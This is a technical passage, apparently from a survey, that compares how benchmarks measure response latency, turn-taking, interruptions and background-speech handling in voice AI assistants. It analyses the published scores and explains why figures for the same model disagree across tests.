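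τ-Voice measures time by the amount of audio exchanged rather than by a wall clock, so the simulated caller's processing time doesn't count. The caller and the assistant exchange audio in 200-millisecond steps, and tool calls return instantly. This makes the calls repeatable, but each reply is timed only to within about 200 milliseconds, and a real caller could wait longer than the measured time.

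A third set of definitions comes from a competition at ICASSP 2026, a signal-processing conference. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes three measures that the organisers took from recorded conversations. Stop latency has its usual meaning. "Response latency" covers only the new answer that follows an interruption, so it is narrower than the term used here. "First response latency" runs from the end of the user's first question to the start of the first reply, which is what most people would call response latency.

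The organisers averaged the three into a single delay, L, and turned it into a score:

delay score = 100 − 40 × log(L / fastest) / log(baseline / fastest)

Here "fastest" is the lowest average delay of any system, 0.624 seconds, and "baseline" is the delay of the organisers' own reference system, 2.531 seconds. Because the score is logarithmic, halving the delay always adds about 20 points, whether from 2.4 seconds to 1.2 or from 1.2 to 0.6. The delay score makes up a fifth of the total, so those 20 points add about 4 to the total score. The fastest entry finished seventh because it handled interruptions and irrelevant speech poorly.

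The formula also ties every score to the fastest competitor. The winning system averaged 1.260 seconds and received a delay score of 79.9. If a new system had averaged 0.312 seconds, half the previous best, the winner's delay score would have fallen to about 73 even though its own delay was the same. Therefore only the delays in seconds, not the scores, can be compared from one year to the next.

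### One model, three figures

GPT-Realtime-1.5, an OpenAI speech-to-speech model, has a latency of 0.59 seconds in Thinking Machines Lab's table, 0.82 in Artificial Analysis's June table (2026) and 0.90 in τ-Voice. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, set to high reasoning, has a latency of 0.94 seconds in Thinking Machines Lab's table and 2.98 in Artificial Analysis's. Results for OpenAI's later GPT-Realtime-2, which also lets developers choose how much it reasons, show that the tests do not always disagree.

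| Model and reasoning setting | Full-Duplex-Bench v1 clips | Big Bench Audio questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 s | 0.82 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 0.94 s | 2.98 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 1.18 s | 1.12 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | not listed | 2.33 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, extra high | 1.63 s | not listed |

The figures on the left come from Thinking Machines Lab. Those on the right come from Artificial Analysis, except GPT-Realtime-2's 1.12 seconds, which comes from *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. That source also gives 2.33 seconds for the high setting, the same as Artificial Analysis, so the 1.12 seconds probably comes from the same test.

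Which model replies faster depends on the type of input. Gemini with high reasoning answers faster than GPT-Realtime-2 with minimal reasoning on conversational clips, but takes more than two and a half times as long on reasoning questions. A buyer who looked at only one of these results might choose the slower model for their calls.

The most likely cause of Gemini's large gap is the difficulty of the questions. A model that reasons before it speaks has much more to work out when asked whether a chain of statements about friends and workmates is deductively valid than when someone in a casual chat finishes a sentence. The GPT-Realtime-2 figures fit this. At the minimal setting, the two tests differ by only 0.06 seconds. With more reasoning allowed, the model took 1.63 seconds to reply to the conversational clips at the highest setting, but 2.33 seconds to reply to the puzzles at a lower one.

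That explanation works less well for GPT-Realtime-1.5, which has no such setting and still took 0.23 seconds longer on the puzzles. Turn detection may account for some of the difference. A detector with a threshold 0.2 seconds longer would produce a gap of about that size, but neither publisher gives the threshold. Distance to the server, server load and how each tester marked the start of speech could also add or remove 0.2 seconds.

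The scoring of early replies is another possible explanation. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Full-Duplex-Bench v1 definition can count speech from before the event as a successful takeover, which lowers the measured latency. A model that often starts early would therefore look quick. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't report how many of GPT-Realtime-1.5's replies on those clips were early.

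The τ-Voice figure is easier to break down because it is an average that includes the reply time. Using the reply time alone, however, widens the disagreement. Full-Duplex-Bench v1 and τ-Voice both claim to measure the interval from the end of the user's speech to the start of the reply, but for the same model the first gives 0.59 seconds and the second gives 1.39. The τ-Voice calls involve account lookups, long instructions and telephone-quality sound, while Full-Duplex-Bench v1 uses short conversational clips. These differences could plausibly more than double the delay, but the published numbers don't show how much each contributes.

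An evaluator could find out why the figures differ between tests by running one model on the same clips and changing the detector's threshold, the server region, the questions, and the rule for early replies one at a time. The code for τ-Voice is public, which makes its part of this work easier. Until someone does this, figures from different tests should go in separate tables, because the difference between them isn't meaningful. It is still reasonable to say that GPT-Realtime-1.5 answered sooner than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with high reasoning, because it did so in both tests that included them.

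### Averages, slow replies and missing replies

Once evaluators have decided when to start and stop timing, each test gives them hundreds of delays to reduce to one or two figures. The mean is the common choice, and Artificial Analysis uses it. In an invented example, one assistant answers 18 of 20 turns in 0.6 seconds and the other two in 4 seconds, for a mean of 0.94 seconds. A second assistant takes 0.95 seconds every time. The means are nearly identical, but callers would describe the two assistants quite differently.

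The first assistant's median delay, which half its replies beat, is 0.6 seconds and does not reflect its slow replies. Those show up in the 95th percentile, the delay that 95% of replies do not exceed, which is 4 seconds. Because a call contains many turns, even rare delays affect a large share of callers. If one reply in twenty is slow and slow replies occur at random, 64% of twenty-turn calls contain at least one.

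LiveKit's *Benchmarks*, a public comparison of models for voice agents, reports medians together with 95th and 99th percentiles. It sends each model the same scripted support call every ten minutes, so the figures reflect both busy and quiet hours. High percentiles need a lot of data. Full-Duplex-Bench v1 has 119 turn-taking clips, so only about six replies would be slower than the 95th percentile, and one odd recording could move it.

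Missing replies distort average latency more than slow ones do. Fukuda and colleagues leave a clip out of the latency calculation if the model has not replied within ten seconds. This is defensible because a reply that never came has no start time, but the latency must then appear alongside the takeover rate, the share of clips in which the model takes the turn. Otherwise a model could improve its average by answering only the easy clips.

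In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, a test of tool use by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest of six systems, taking an average of 4.25 seconds to deliver the answer, but it never spoke in 22 of the 100 scenarios. It answered every easy scenario and left 46.7% of the hard ones unanswered. Unless the researchers assigned a delay to the missing replies, its average covers an easier set of tasks than its rivals faced. In 86% of the silent cases the model had still called the tools, so a caller's booking might have gone through without any spoken confirmation.

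An evaluator can fix the median simply by treating a missing reply as slower than any reply that arrived. The median of all 100 scenarios is then still a finite delay, close to the 64th percentile for the answered scenarios. The 95th percentile for Gemini Live 3.1 would be "no reply", which is accurate. LiveKit similarly counts failures and timeouts as part of the result.

Talking over the user can make an assistant look faster, depending on how the evaluator counts early replies. Suppose one reply starts 0.6 seconds before the user finishes and three others start 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 seconds after. The mean delay is 0.40 seconds if the evaluator keeps the negative number, 0.55 if the early reply counts as zero, and 0.73 if it is left out. Lin and colleagues classify a negative delay as an interruption, and Fukuda and colleagues accept replies up to 0.4 seconds early because people overlap a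 little too. Either treatment is better than counting early replies as zero without saying so, as long as the report gives the number of early replies separately.

A shorter latency isn't always better, so Fukuda and colleagues also measure how far each reply falls from when the person in the original recording answered. If that person took 0.4 seconds, replies after 0.1 and 0.7 seconds are equally far off, though the first would rank higher on latency alone. This measure suits casual conversation, where people's own timing is a sensible guide. It makes less sense for a question that a person could answer at once but a machine has to look up.

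The tester's location also affects the measured reply time. Lin and colleagues ran every cloud model from one server region with a fast connection, and acknowledge that varying load and network delay still affected their times. LiveKit also tests from a single place but measures the network round trip separately, so a reader in another country can substitute their own round-trip time.

Distance matters most when a call begins, because setting up the connection can take several network round trips between the device and the server. Uberti and Malkani report that OpenAI cut the startup of its audio connection from six round trips to one. For a user whose round trip takes 200 milliseconds, that shortens the wait from 1.2 seconds to 0.2. A test that starts timing after the connection opens does not measure this wait.

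Laboratory latency figures can be misleading, as OpenAI engineers found when they secretly sent a growing share of real ChatGPT voice sessions to GPT-Live while the older system kept answering users. Under real traffic, a supporting component reached its limit earlier than load tests had predicted, so requests piled up and delays compounded. Distant servers added delay at several points, so the team began to break latency down by user location. They also found that some metrics mixed different sources of latency, and that the overall figures on some dashboards hid problems in individual engines.

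Invented numbers can illustrate the last problem. Suppose 50 engines share the calls equally, 49 of them reply in 0.6 seconds, and one takes 5 seconds. The mean rises to only 0.69 seconds, and the median and 95th percentile stay at 0.6, but the 99th percentile rises to 5 seconds. Callers on the faulty engine may get every reply five seconds late, because a call tends to stay on the engine where it started. Grouping the delays by call as well as by reply will show this.

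Uberti and Malkani say that the rewritten system delivers audio frames as smoothly at the 95th percentile as the old system did at the median. This comparison does not measure reply times. They give no distribution of response latencies for GPT-Live, only the aim of answering in under a second.

### The first sound and the first useful words

A latency measure that stops at the first sound can count "um" as the start of a reply. Developers know that silence bothers callers, and some models now fill it on purpose. GPT-Realtime-2 can open with an optional phrase such as "let me check that" and can narrate its tool calls while they run. Time to first audio, as Artificial Analysis defines it, would end when that opening phrase begins, so turning the phrase on could lower the measured latency without making the answer arrive any sooner.

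Lin and colleagues measure the wait in three ways. First response latency runs until the assistant says anything, tool call latency until it first calls a tool, and task completion latency until it starts to deliver the fact or confirmation the user wanted. To find when that delivery starts, they give the language model GPT-4o the timestamped words and have it separate the filler from the sentence that carries the information. They also report a filler rate, the share of responses that open with a sentence that carries no information.

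Their test used 100 recordings of real people who hesitated, paused and corrected themselves. The requests needed one or more tool calls.

| System | First word | Answer | Filler rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox v0.7 | 3.88 s | 8.40 s | 88.0% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 3.95 s | 4.25 s | 31.7% |
| Grok | 5.97 s | 6.65 s | 44.3% |
| GPT-Realtime | 6.36 s | 6.89 s | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 7.03 s | 7.26 s | 8.9% |
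| Cascaded system | 8.78 s | 10.12 s | 26.9% |

Ultravox, an open-weight speech model, is the first to speak, after about four seconds, but its callers wait another four and a half seconds for the answer, which makes it second to last on that measure. The GPT-Realtime in this table is version 1.5, the same model that took 0.59 seconds to reply on conversational clips. It is ten times slower here because it has to work through tool calls and seldom speaks while doing so. The simulated tools in this test replied instantly, so the wait would be longer with a real airline's database.

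Ultravox also often began its filler before the user had finished, and it interrupted in 47.9% of turns. In one scenario, the user was asking for a flight and correcting both the destination and the date when Ultravox broke in, 1.36 seconds before the user finished, with a promise to update the user's passport number. Lin and colleagues show negative delays like this in individual cases. If the averages include them too, the interruptions make Ultravox's first-word time look even better.

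Early tool calls can shorten the wait in a similarly doubtful way. In the same scenario, Gemini Live 3.1 began its flight search 2.27 seconds before the user had finished, and searched for Rome when the user had just changed the destination to Milan. Its first sound came 2.56 seconds after the end of the request. GPT-Realtime took 4.40 seconds and got both corrections right. An early start isn't a fault in itself, since people also answer promptly by thinking ahead, but they revise the plan when the question changes. Latency figures should therefore appear with the share of correct results from the same clips.

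The time to the first sound is still useful. Fillers made long waits seem shorter in the virtual-reality study by Maslych and colleagues, and a caller who hears "let me check" knows that the call is still connected and the request got through. It makes sense to publish the time to the first sound, the time to the answer and the filler rate, so that readers can tell whether the assistant quickly gave an answer or only a filler.

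LiveKit's benchmark measures the time to the text model's first complete sentence, because that is when a cascaded agent can start talking. A model that opens with a short fragment can produce its first token well before then. This measure is better than time to first token, but it still counts filler sentences such as "Sure, I can help you with that." Telling filler from content takes a human or model judge, and Lin and colleagues' judge could mislabel a sentence. For a few dozen calls, it is worth having a person check the labels.

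The distinction matters even more when the voice model delegates work to a background model, because each has its own delay and the voice model's is shorter. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) leaves end-to-end latency out of its results table because some background models ran on local machines and others through cloud services, so their delays were not comparable. It keeps the filler rate in the table and reports the voice model's turn-taking latency separately. That was a fair decision for comparing those systems, but the voice model's latency alone does not show how long users waited for an answer.

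Uberti and Malkani count the whole loop toward the assistant's responsiveness, including routing, prompt processing, the background model's work and its tool calls. They tune the system to shorten the time until the background model produces something useful to the conversation. An outside evaluator can measure the same interval from a recording, without access to the background model, if someone marks where the useful part begins.

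The start of that interval can be ambiguous as well. Suppose the caller in OpenAI's appointment example asks about Friday at 0 seconds, says "after lunch, please" at 3, and hears "two o'clock is free" at 5. The wait was five seconds from the question, but only about one second from the end of the caller's addition. A model that ignored the addition and offered nine in the morning at 4 seconds would have had a shorter wait, measured from the question. The evaluator should log the end of every user remark that changes the request, and time the answer from both the original question and the latest change. The gap between the two times also shows how often the assistant's chatter kept the caller occupied while it worked on the request.

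## Testing pauses, interruptions and background speech with recorded audio

Response latency measures how soon an assistant speaks when it should, but not whether it also starts talking when the user pauses to think, or stops because someone laughed in the next room. The simplest way to test for these errors is to play the assistant a recording of a user, record its output, and align the two recordings in time. Every system then hears the same pauses and interruptions.

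Much of the published evidence comes from *Full-Duplex-Bench*, which researchers at National Taiwan University and three American universities released in 2025, and from its extension, v1.5. Thinking Machines Lab shortens the name to "FD-bench", but *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate test, so a score reported under that name could refer to either one.

### Pauses and turn endings

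Version 1.0 covers four behaviours, with 727 clips.

| Behaviour | Clips | Where the speech comes from | Good takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting through a pause | 216 | CANDOR conversations | low |
| Waiting through a pause | 137 | synthetic | low |
| Giving backchannels | 55 | recorded conversations | low |
| Taking the turn when the user finishes | 119 | CANDOR conversations | high |
| Answering an interruption | 200 | synthetic | high |

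For each clip, a program streams the user's audio to the assistant and saves the assistant's audio on the same timeline. A speech recogniser turns the assistant's audio into words with start and end times, and a script uses these to determine whether the assistant took the turn. The assistant counts as taking the turn unless it is silent or gives only a backchannel, which the benchmark defines as speech that lasts less than one second and contains fewer than two words. A quick "mm-hmm" is therefore a backchannel, but a quick "got it" counts as taking the turn because it has two words.

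A high takeover rate is good at the end of a turn but bad during a pause. An assistant that never speaks gets a perfect score on pauses and zero on turn endings, and one that talks constantly gets the reverse. CANDOR supplies clips of both situations, so subtracting the pause rate from the turn-ending rate gives a rough measure of whether an assistant can tell them apart. A perfect assistant would score 100, and one that ignores the difference would score about 0. The results for Moshi, Freeze-Omni, Gemini Live and dGSLM, an early research model, come from the original test. *An LLM Is All You Need* reports the rest, including those for a new system from the company AveraLabs.

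| System | Takes the turn in a pause | Takes the turn at the end | Difference | Response latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 12.0% | 100.0% | 88.0 | 1.47 s |
| AveraLabs' system | 26.7% | 99.7% | 73.0 | 0.44 s |
| Gemini Live 2.0 | 31.0% | 65.5% | 34.5 | 1.30 s |
| PersonaPlex | 66.2% | 99.2% | 33.0 | 0.07 s |
| dGSLM | 93.5% | 97.5% | 4.0 | 0.35 s |
| Moshi | 98.0% | 94.1% | −3.9 | 0.27 s |
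| Freeze-Omni | 48.1% | 33.6% | −14.5 | 0.95 s |

Moshi took the turn at 94.1% of turn endings, but it also talked through almost every pause. Freeze-Omni, an open-source system with a separate module for deciding when to speak, took the turn more often in the middle of the user's turn than at the end. GPT-Realtime was the best at telling pauses from turn endings but the slowest to answer, another example of the trade-off between answering quickly and avoiding interruptions.

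PersonaPlex's response latency of 0.07 seconds is implausibly low. Researchers at JSALT, a summer workshop on speech technology, reran the test in 2026. Their *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs* explains that the scoring script counts early replies as zero, so PersonaPlex probably replied early many times.

Some systems handle synthetic pauses better than real ones. GPT-Realtime took the turn in 1% of the clips with synthetic pauses and 12% of the clips with real pauses from CANDOR. The synthetic pauses come from a tag that makes the speech synthesiser stop briefly, whereas a person who pauses may also let their pitch fall or trail off in a way that sounds finished. Freeze-Omni, though, did worse on the synthetic clips.

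For interruptions, the test also measures how long the assistant takes to respond, and GPT-4o rates the response from 0 to 5. Moshi took the turn after every interruption, in 0.26 seconds on average, but its responses scored only 0.8. Freeze-Omni took 1.41 seconds and scored 3.6. Here again, takeover rate and latency alone would have wrongly ranked Moshi first.

### Scoring the timing of backchannels

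A speaker telling a long story may wonder whether a silent assistant is still there, so v1.0 also tests whether the assistant gives backchannels of its own. AveraLabs' system produced one about every 14 seconds, and Gemini Live one about every 83. Their timing is harder to measure than their frequency because there is no single correct moment for an "mm-hmm".

The benchmark uses human listeners as its reference. In an earlier study, 118 native speakers of American English listened to 28 minutes of conversation and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever it felt appropriate, with an average of 59 people responding to each clip. The benchmark cuts each clip into 200-millisecond windows and calculates the share of human responses that fall in each one. It does the same for the assistant's backchannels, then measures how far apart the two distributions are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

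JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P is the assistant's share in each window, Q is the human share, and the sums run over all the windows. A JSD of 0 means identical timing, and 1 means that the two never overlap. The test skips clips in which the assistant took the turn. If the assistant said nothing, the test spreads the assistant's share evenly over all the windows, as though it had responded at random.

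Suppose a clip has ten windows, and half the human responses fall in the fifth and half in the sixth. An assistant that says "mm-hmm" once, in the sixth window, scores 0.31, where lower is better. If it responds a fifth of a second later, in the seventh, it scores 1. An assistant that stays silent scores 0.61, which is better than responding one window too late. Real listeners' responses are more spread out than in this example, which reduces the effect, but a good timing score is still not very informative without the number of backchannels.

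The published scores are poor. Gemini Live got 0.896 and Freeze-Omni 0.997, while PersonaPlex, the best of the systems in the table above, got 0.649. Moshi's score of 0.957 is also puzzling, because Moshi took the turn in all 55 clips, which by the benchmark's own rule left no clips to score.

### Speech that arrives while the assistant is talking

Of the v1.0 clips, only the interruptions are meant to overlap the assistant's speech. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, built a test entirely around overlap. It has 499 clips, all synthetic, in four scenarios:

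- In 200 clips, the user interrupts with a new request.
- In 99, the user says something like "yeah" or "mm-hmm".
- In 100, the user speaks to someone else, for example to reassure a grandmother.
- In 100, another voice talks in the background about something unrelated.

To make the user sound turned away from the microphone, the researchers lowered the volume by 8 decibels, dulled the high frequencies and added two faint reflections. The background voices are 15 decibels quieter, with an echo and no frequencies above about 3 kilohertz. An assistant could therefore use loudness and tone, as well as the words, to decide whether a remark is meant for it.

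GPT-4o assigns one of four labels to a transcript of what the assistant says after the overlap. The label is "respond" if the assistant addressed what it heard, "resume" if it carried on with what it was saying, "uncertain" if it asked for clarification, and "unknown" if it gave an irrelevant reply or stayed silent. The right label is "respond" for an interruption and "resume" for the other three scenarios, although a brief check such as "are you talking to me?" is acceptable after a side conversation or a background voice.

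The test also records stop latency and response latency. A short stop latency is good when the user interrupts, but a long one is better in the other scenarios because the assistant should not have stopped.

| System | Interruption: responds | Backchannel: resumes | Talk to others: resumes | Background speech: resumes | Stop latency after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% | 0.23 s |
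| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 80% | 25% | 25% | 1.42 s |
| Moshi | 50% | 6% | 19% | 7% | 1.16 s |
| Gemini Live 2.0 | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% | 2.20 s |
| Nova Sonic (Amazon) | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 2.25 s |

GPT-4o Realtime stopped almost instantly whenever anyone spoke, even to someone else, and answered 91% of remarks not meant for it. Nova Sonic ignored nearly everything, including 71% of real interruptions. A simple average of the four scenarios ranks Nova Sonic first by a wide margin, with 78% against 39% for GPT-4o Realtime. That ranking makes sense for an assistant in a noisy kitchen, but it should be nearly reversed for one that reads long lists to callers who want to interrupt.

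The "resume" label can also cover a pause that a user would notice. In response to a backchannel, GPT-4o Realtime stopped within 0.21 seconds on average and started again 1.32 seconds after the backchannel ended. If the user's "mm-hmm" lasts 0.4 seconds, the assistant is silent for about 1.5 seconds before continuing from where it stopped. GPT-4o labels that "resume", the same as if the assistant had never paused.

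Lin and colleagues also compared each assistant's voice before and after a successful interruption, because people tend to change their delivery when they start again. GPT-4o Realtime sped up by about 19 words a minute and raised its pitch slightly. Moshi sped up by about 60 words a minute and its pitch fell, which the researchers describe as hurried.

### Emergencies and human recordings

All the scenarios so far treat the assistant's interruptions as mistakes, but sometimes an assistant ought to interrupt, for example when a user mentions a smell of gas in the middle of a long question. *FLEXI* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes such emergencies in a test with six scenarios, all in synthetic speech. Gemini and VITA-1.5, an open-source model, never interrupted in an emergency, while Moshi did so in 39% of cases and Freeze-Omni in 54%. GPT-4o rated how well the replies recognised the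 emergency, and gave Moshi only 0.8 out of 5 and Freeze-Omni 1.8. Gemini's replies, which came after the user had finished, scored 2.2. Ge and colleagues conclude that Moshi and Freeze-Omni interrupted because they were bad at taking turns.

FLEXI's pause results differ from those of v1.0. Gemini took the turn in 84% of FLEXI's pauses, compared with 26% and 31% in the two sets of v1.0 clips. Moshi, which had talked through nearly all of v1.0's pauses, took the turn in 55% of FLEXI's, the lowest rate in the test. The two tests used different versions of Gemini, different speech, different scoring windows and possibly pauses of different lengths. Version 1.0 uses CANDOR pauses of 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, while Ge and colleagues stress that users often stop for much longer to think. Takeover rates are hard to interpret without knowing how long the pauses were.

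The ICASSP 2026 competition replaced synthetic voices with human ones. Wang and colleagues had a language model write dialogues containing interruptions and asides, and professional actors performed the dialogues in Chinese and English. The test set has 5,000 examples in nine scenarios. Five are kinds of interruption: a follow-up question, a complaint, a request to repeat something, a change of topic and an order to stop. The other four test whether the assistant refrains from responding during backchannels, pauses, a third person's speech and remarks the user makes to someone else.

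The scoring largely follows v1.5, with stricter rules for pauses and for third parties who speak before the user. In those cases, the assistant fails if it replies before the user has finished the question. The scores for interruptions and for holding back each count twice as much as the delay score.

| System | Interruptions | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie_asr (first place) | 79.3 | 72.2 |
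| Badcat (second place) | 89.7 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79.8 | 36.5 |
| Freeze-Omni | 29.6 | 50.2 |
| Moshi | 35.4 | 22.8 |

Cookie_asr won because it was much better at staying silent when it should not respond, not because it handled interruptions best. It is a cascaded system, meaning a chain of separate programs, while the two entries that Wang and colleagues identify as end-to-end models finished fifth and seventh. This test measures behaviour, and a cascaded system with a good classifier for stray speech can still beat a single model.

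In v1.5, Gemini 2.0 ignored most interruptions and nearly all remarks to other people. Gemini 2.5's results are nearly the opposite, and FLEXI also found that Gemini stopped for 94% of interruptions. The newer version may stop more readily, but the clips also changed. It would still be unwise to assume that a system's old weaknesses persist.

The competition may penalise correct behaviour in the scenario where the user tells the assistant to stop. The assistant should then fall silent, but only "respond" counts as correct in an interruption, and v1.5's definitions put silence under "unknown". Wang and colleagues used their own prompts for the labelling, which may make an exception for this case. Anyone who reuses the protocol should check whether they do before trusting the scores for that scenario.

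### How much the scores move

Small sets of clips produce uncertain scores. Suppose an assistant handles 44 of the 55 backchannel clips correctly, or 80%. The Wilson formula gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with that result:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a result of 80% on a sample of 55, the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 88%. The same result on the 200 interruption clips would have an interval of 74% to 85%.

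Suppose one system handles 44 of the 55 clips correctly and a rival handles 38, a gap of 11 percentage points. Because both were tested on the same clips, the fairest comparison counts the clips that only one of them handled correctly. Say the first system alone was right on eight clips and the rival alone on two. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. An 11-point gap on this scenario is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

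The interval accounts only for variation in which clips are in the set. Results also vary from run to run when a model chooses its output partly at random. AveraLabs ran its system three times, and it took the turn in seven, eight and nine of the 55 backchannel clips. It resumed after 19% to 30% of the v1.5 backchannels, depending on the run. *An LLM Is All You Need* warns that a difference of a few points between systems is within this variation.

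Settings unrelated to turn-taking can greatly change the results. JSALT ran PersonaPlex twice with the same weights, instructions and random seed, changing only the voice it spoke in. With one voice, it took the turn in 23% of the synthetic pauses, and its measured latency at turn endings was 0.40 seconds. With the other, it took the turn in 64% of the pauses, and the latency was 0.02 seconds. Choosing the other voice could reverse almost any ranking of PersonaPlex against similar systems.

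Published baselines have the same problem. *DiffuPlex* (Kim, 2026) reran Moshi and found that it took the turn in 58% of the backchannel clips, compared with 100% in the original test. It also found a takeover rate of 31% for PersonaPlex on synthetic pauses, whereas other papers copy a figure of 58%. Researchers often save money by comparing a new system with old published numbers, but those numbers can be off by more than the claimed improvement. The only safe comparison is to rerun every system with the same script and state the voice and instructions used.

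A good score on one set of pauses may not carry over to another. AveraLabs' system took the turn in 17% of v1.0's synthetic pauses and 27% of the real ones. It interrupted on 53% of 30 pause items in InteractionBench, another recorded-audio test, built by an overlapping group of researchers.

### One model, 96.1 and 46.8

In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab gave GPT-Realtime-2, at its minimal reasoning setting, an average of 46.8 on v1.5. In June, Artificial Analysis reported that the same model at the same setting led its test of conversational dynamics with 96.1%.

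Artificial Analysis takes its pause and turn-ending scenarios from v1.0 and its interruption and backchannel scenarios from v1.5. It leaves out the other half of the v1.5 scenarios, in which the user talks to someone else or there is speech in the background.

From this we can estimate how the model did on the missing half, assuming that both testers score the shared scenarios the same way and weight all scenarios equally. An average of 96.1 over four scenarios is 384.4 points out of 400. Pauses and turn endings can account for at most 200 of them, so interruptions and backchannels must account for at least 184.4. An average of 46.8 on v1.5 is 187.2 points, which leaves at most 2.8 for talk to others and background speech, or 1.4% on average. The model would have failed nearly every time someone spoke to another person or a voice came from the background.

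Thinking Machines Lab published only each model's average, not the four scores behind it, so nobody can confirm this estimate directly. The closest check is GPT-4o Realtime, an earlier OpenAI model for which Lin and colleagues published all four scores. It resumed after 2% of remarks to others and 4% of background speech. It also had the same gap between the tests, with 89.8% on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard and a simple average of 39% on v1.5. These results make an estimate of nearly zero for its successor believable.

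Artificial Analysis probably doesn't score backchannel clips the way Lin and colleagues do, who count a clip as a success only if the assistant resumes. Under that rule, with equal weights and v1.0's synthetic pause clips, the published scores of Moshi and Freeze-Omni would average 37.9% and 55.4% on Artificial Analysis's four scenarios. Artificial Analysis's *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists them at 61.0% and 58.7%. If any reaction except answering the "mm-hmm" counts as a success, the averages become 60.9% and 58.6%, each within 0.1 percentage points of the leaderboard. This is only an inference from two systems, because Artificial Analysis gives no weights and, according to its methodology, the assistant must continue its response.

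GPT-4o Realtime resumed after 70% of backchannels and answered only 3%, so it would score 70% under a rule that requires resuming and 97% under the looser rule, which only requires not answering. If GPT-Realtime-2 gained the same 27 points on backchannels, its maximum average score on the two missing scenarios would rise from 1.4% to about 15%. Under either rule, the model handles stray speech badly, and the 96.1% score doesn't reflect this because it leaves out those scenarios.

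The missing scenarios also change how the models rank. Artificial Analysis's figures below are from its current leaderboard, and the v1.5 figures are from Thinking Machines Lab.

| Model | Artificial Analysis's four scenarios | v1.5 average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 96.1% | 46.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 95.7% | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 74.3% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 72.3% | 54.3 |
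| Thinking Machines Lab's model | not listed | 77.8 |

Gemini at its minimal setting trails GPT-Realtime-2 by 24 points in the first column and leads it by 7.5 in the second. Someone who wants an assistant for a quiet office could reasonably use the first column, while a restaurant should look at the second and, if possible, at the scenario scores behind it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, GPT-Live-1 scores 94.9% or 97.3%, depending on which background model it works with, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 scores 92.7% or 95.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. GPT-Live-1 therefore leads by at most 4.6 points, and its lower score is slightly below GPT-Realtime-2.1's higher one. A 30-point gain would be impossible on this leaderboard because GPT-Realtime-2.1 already scores above 92%.

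The 30-point gain probably comes from v1.5, whose four overlap scenarios OpenAI also tested. If the scores for interruptions and backchannels stayed the same, those for background speech and talk to others would have to rise by an average of 60 points to raise the overall average by 30. That would be a large and useful improvement in ignoring stray speech, possible only because the older model had so much room to improve. OpenAI was testing its own model, however, and anyone who needs this ability would do well to ask for separate scores on those two scenarios.

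### What a recording cannot do

A recording of a user keeps playing whatever the assistant does, whereas a person interrupted during a pause would stop, complain or forget what they were saying. Tests with recorded audio can therefore count these interruptions but can't measure how they affect the rest of the conversation.

A recorded interruption can also come too late. In v1.0, the interrupting speech begins about seven seconds after the first question ends. An assistant that gives a four-second answer straight away has already finished by then, so the clip only tests how it handles an ordinary new question. Assistants that give longer answers face a harder test because they are still speaking. An evaluator can correct for this by checking whether the assistant was speaking when the interruption began in each clip, and reporting how many clips met this condition.

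Synthetic clips leave out much of what a microphone picks up. AveraLabs found that an early version of its model, trained on clean synthetic speech, scored 4.31 out of 5 when answering questions in clean audio but only 1.10 when the same audio contained a faint room hum. This was an internal check with 13 questions, but the drop is large enough to suggest that a system can do well on clean clips and fail in an ordinary living room.

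Developers can also tune a system to the clips without training on them. The CANDOR pauses in v1.0 last no more than one second, and each turn-ending clip is followed by five seconds of silence. A turn detector that reliably waits for 1.1 seconds of silence would therefore pass nearly all the clips for both behaviours. The only drawback would be slower replies, and Artificial Analysis's percentage for conversational dynamics doesn't include response time. The current leader on that measure, StepAudio 3 Realtime, scores 98.9% but takes an average of 8.83 seconds to start speaking on the company's reasoning questions. Three models score above 98%, so these four scenarios no longer distinguish the best systems well. New clips with longer pauses would be harder to tune for if the evaluator kept them private.

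*Full-Duplex-Bench* acknowledges that it doesn't connect the behaviours it measures to what people prefer. Kim partly tested this connection by paying people online to rate recordings of the interruption clips. They gave PersonaPlex's conversations 4.10 out of 5 and Moshi's 2.86, and the automated judge ranked the two systems in the same order. However, the judge gave its highest score to a version of Kim's own system whose voice listeners rated clearly less natural than PersonaPlex's (3.54 against 3.90). The judge scores the words of a reply, so it cannot detect when a voice has become unpleasant to listen to.

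Some of these limits disappear if the user can respond to the assistant. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) replaces the fixed clips with an automated examiner that talks to the assistant over several turns.

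## Testing whole conversations with a simulated caller

A simulated caller is a program that plays the user in a spoken test conversation. The evaluator gives it a reason for calling and some facts, and it decides what to say and when based on what the assistant has said so far. It can spell out a name that the assistant got wrong, turn down an unsuitable offer or hang up. One call can therefore show both whether the assistant solved the caller's problem and how it dealt with pauses, interruptions and noise.

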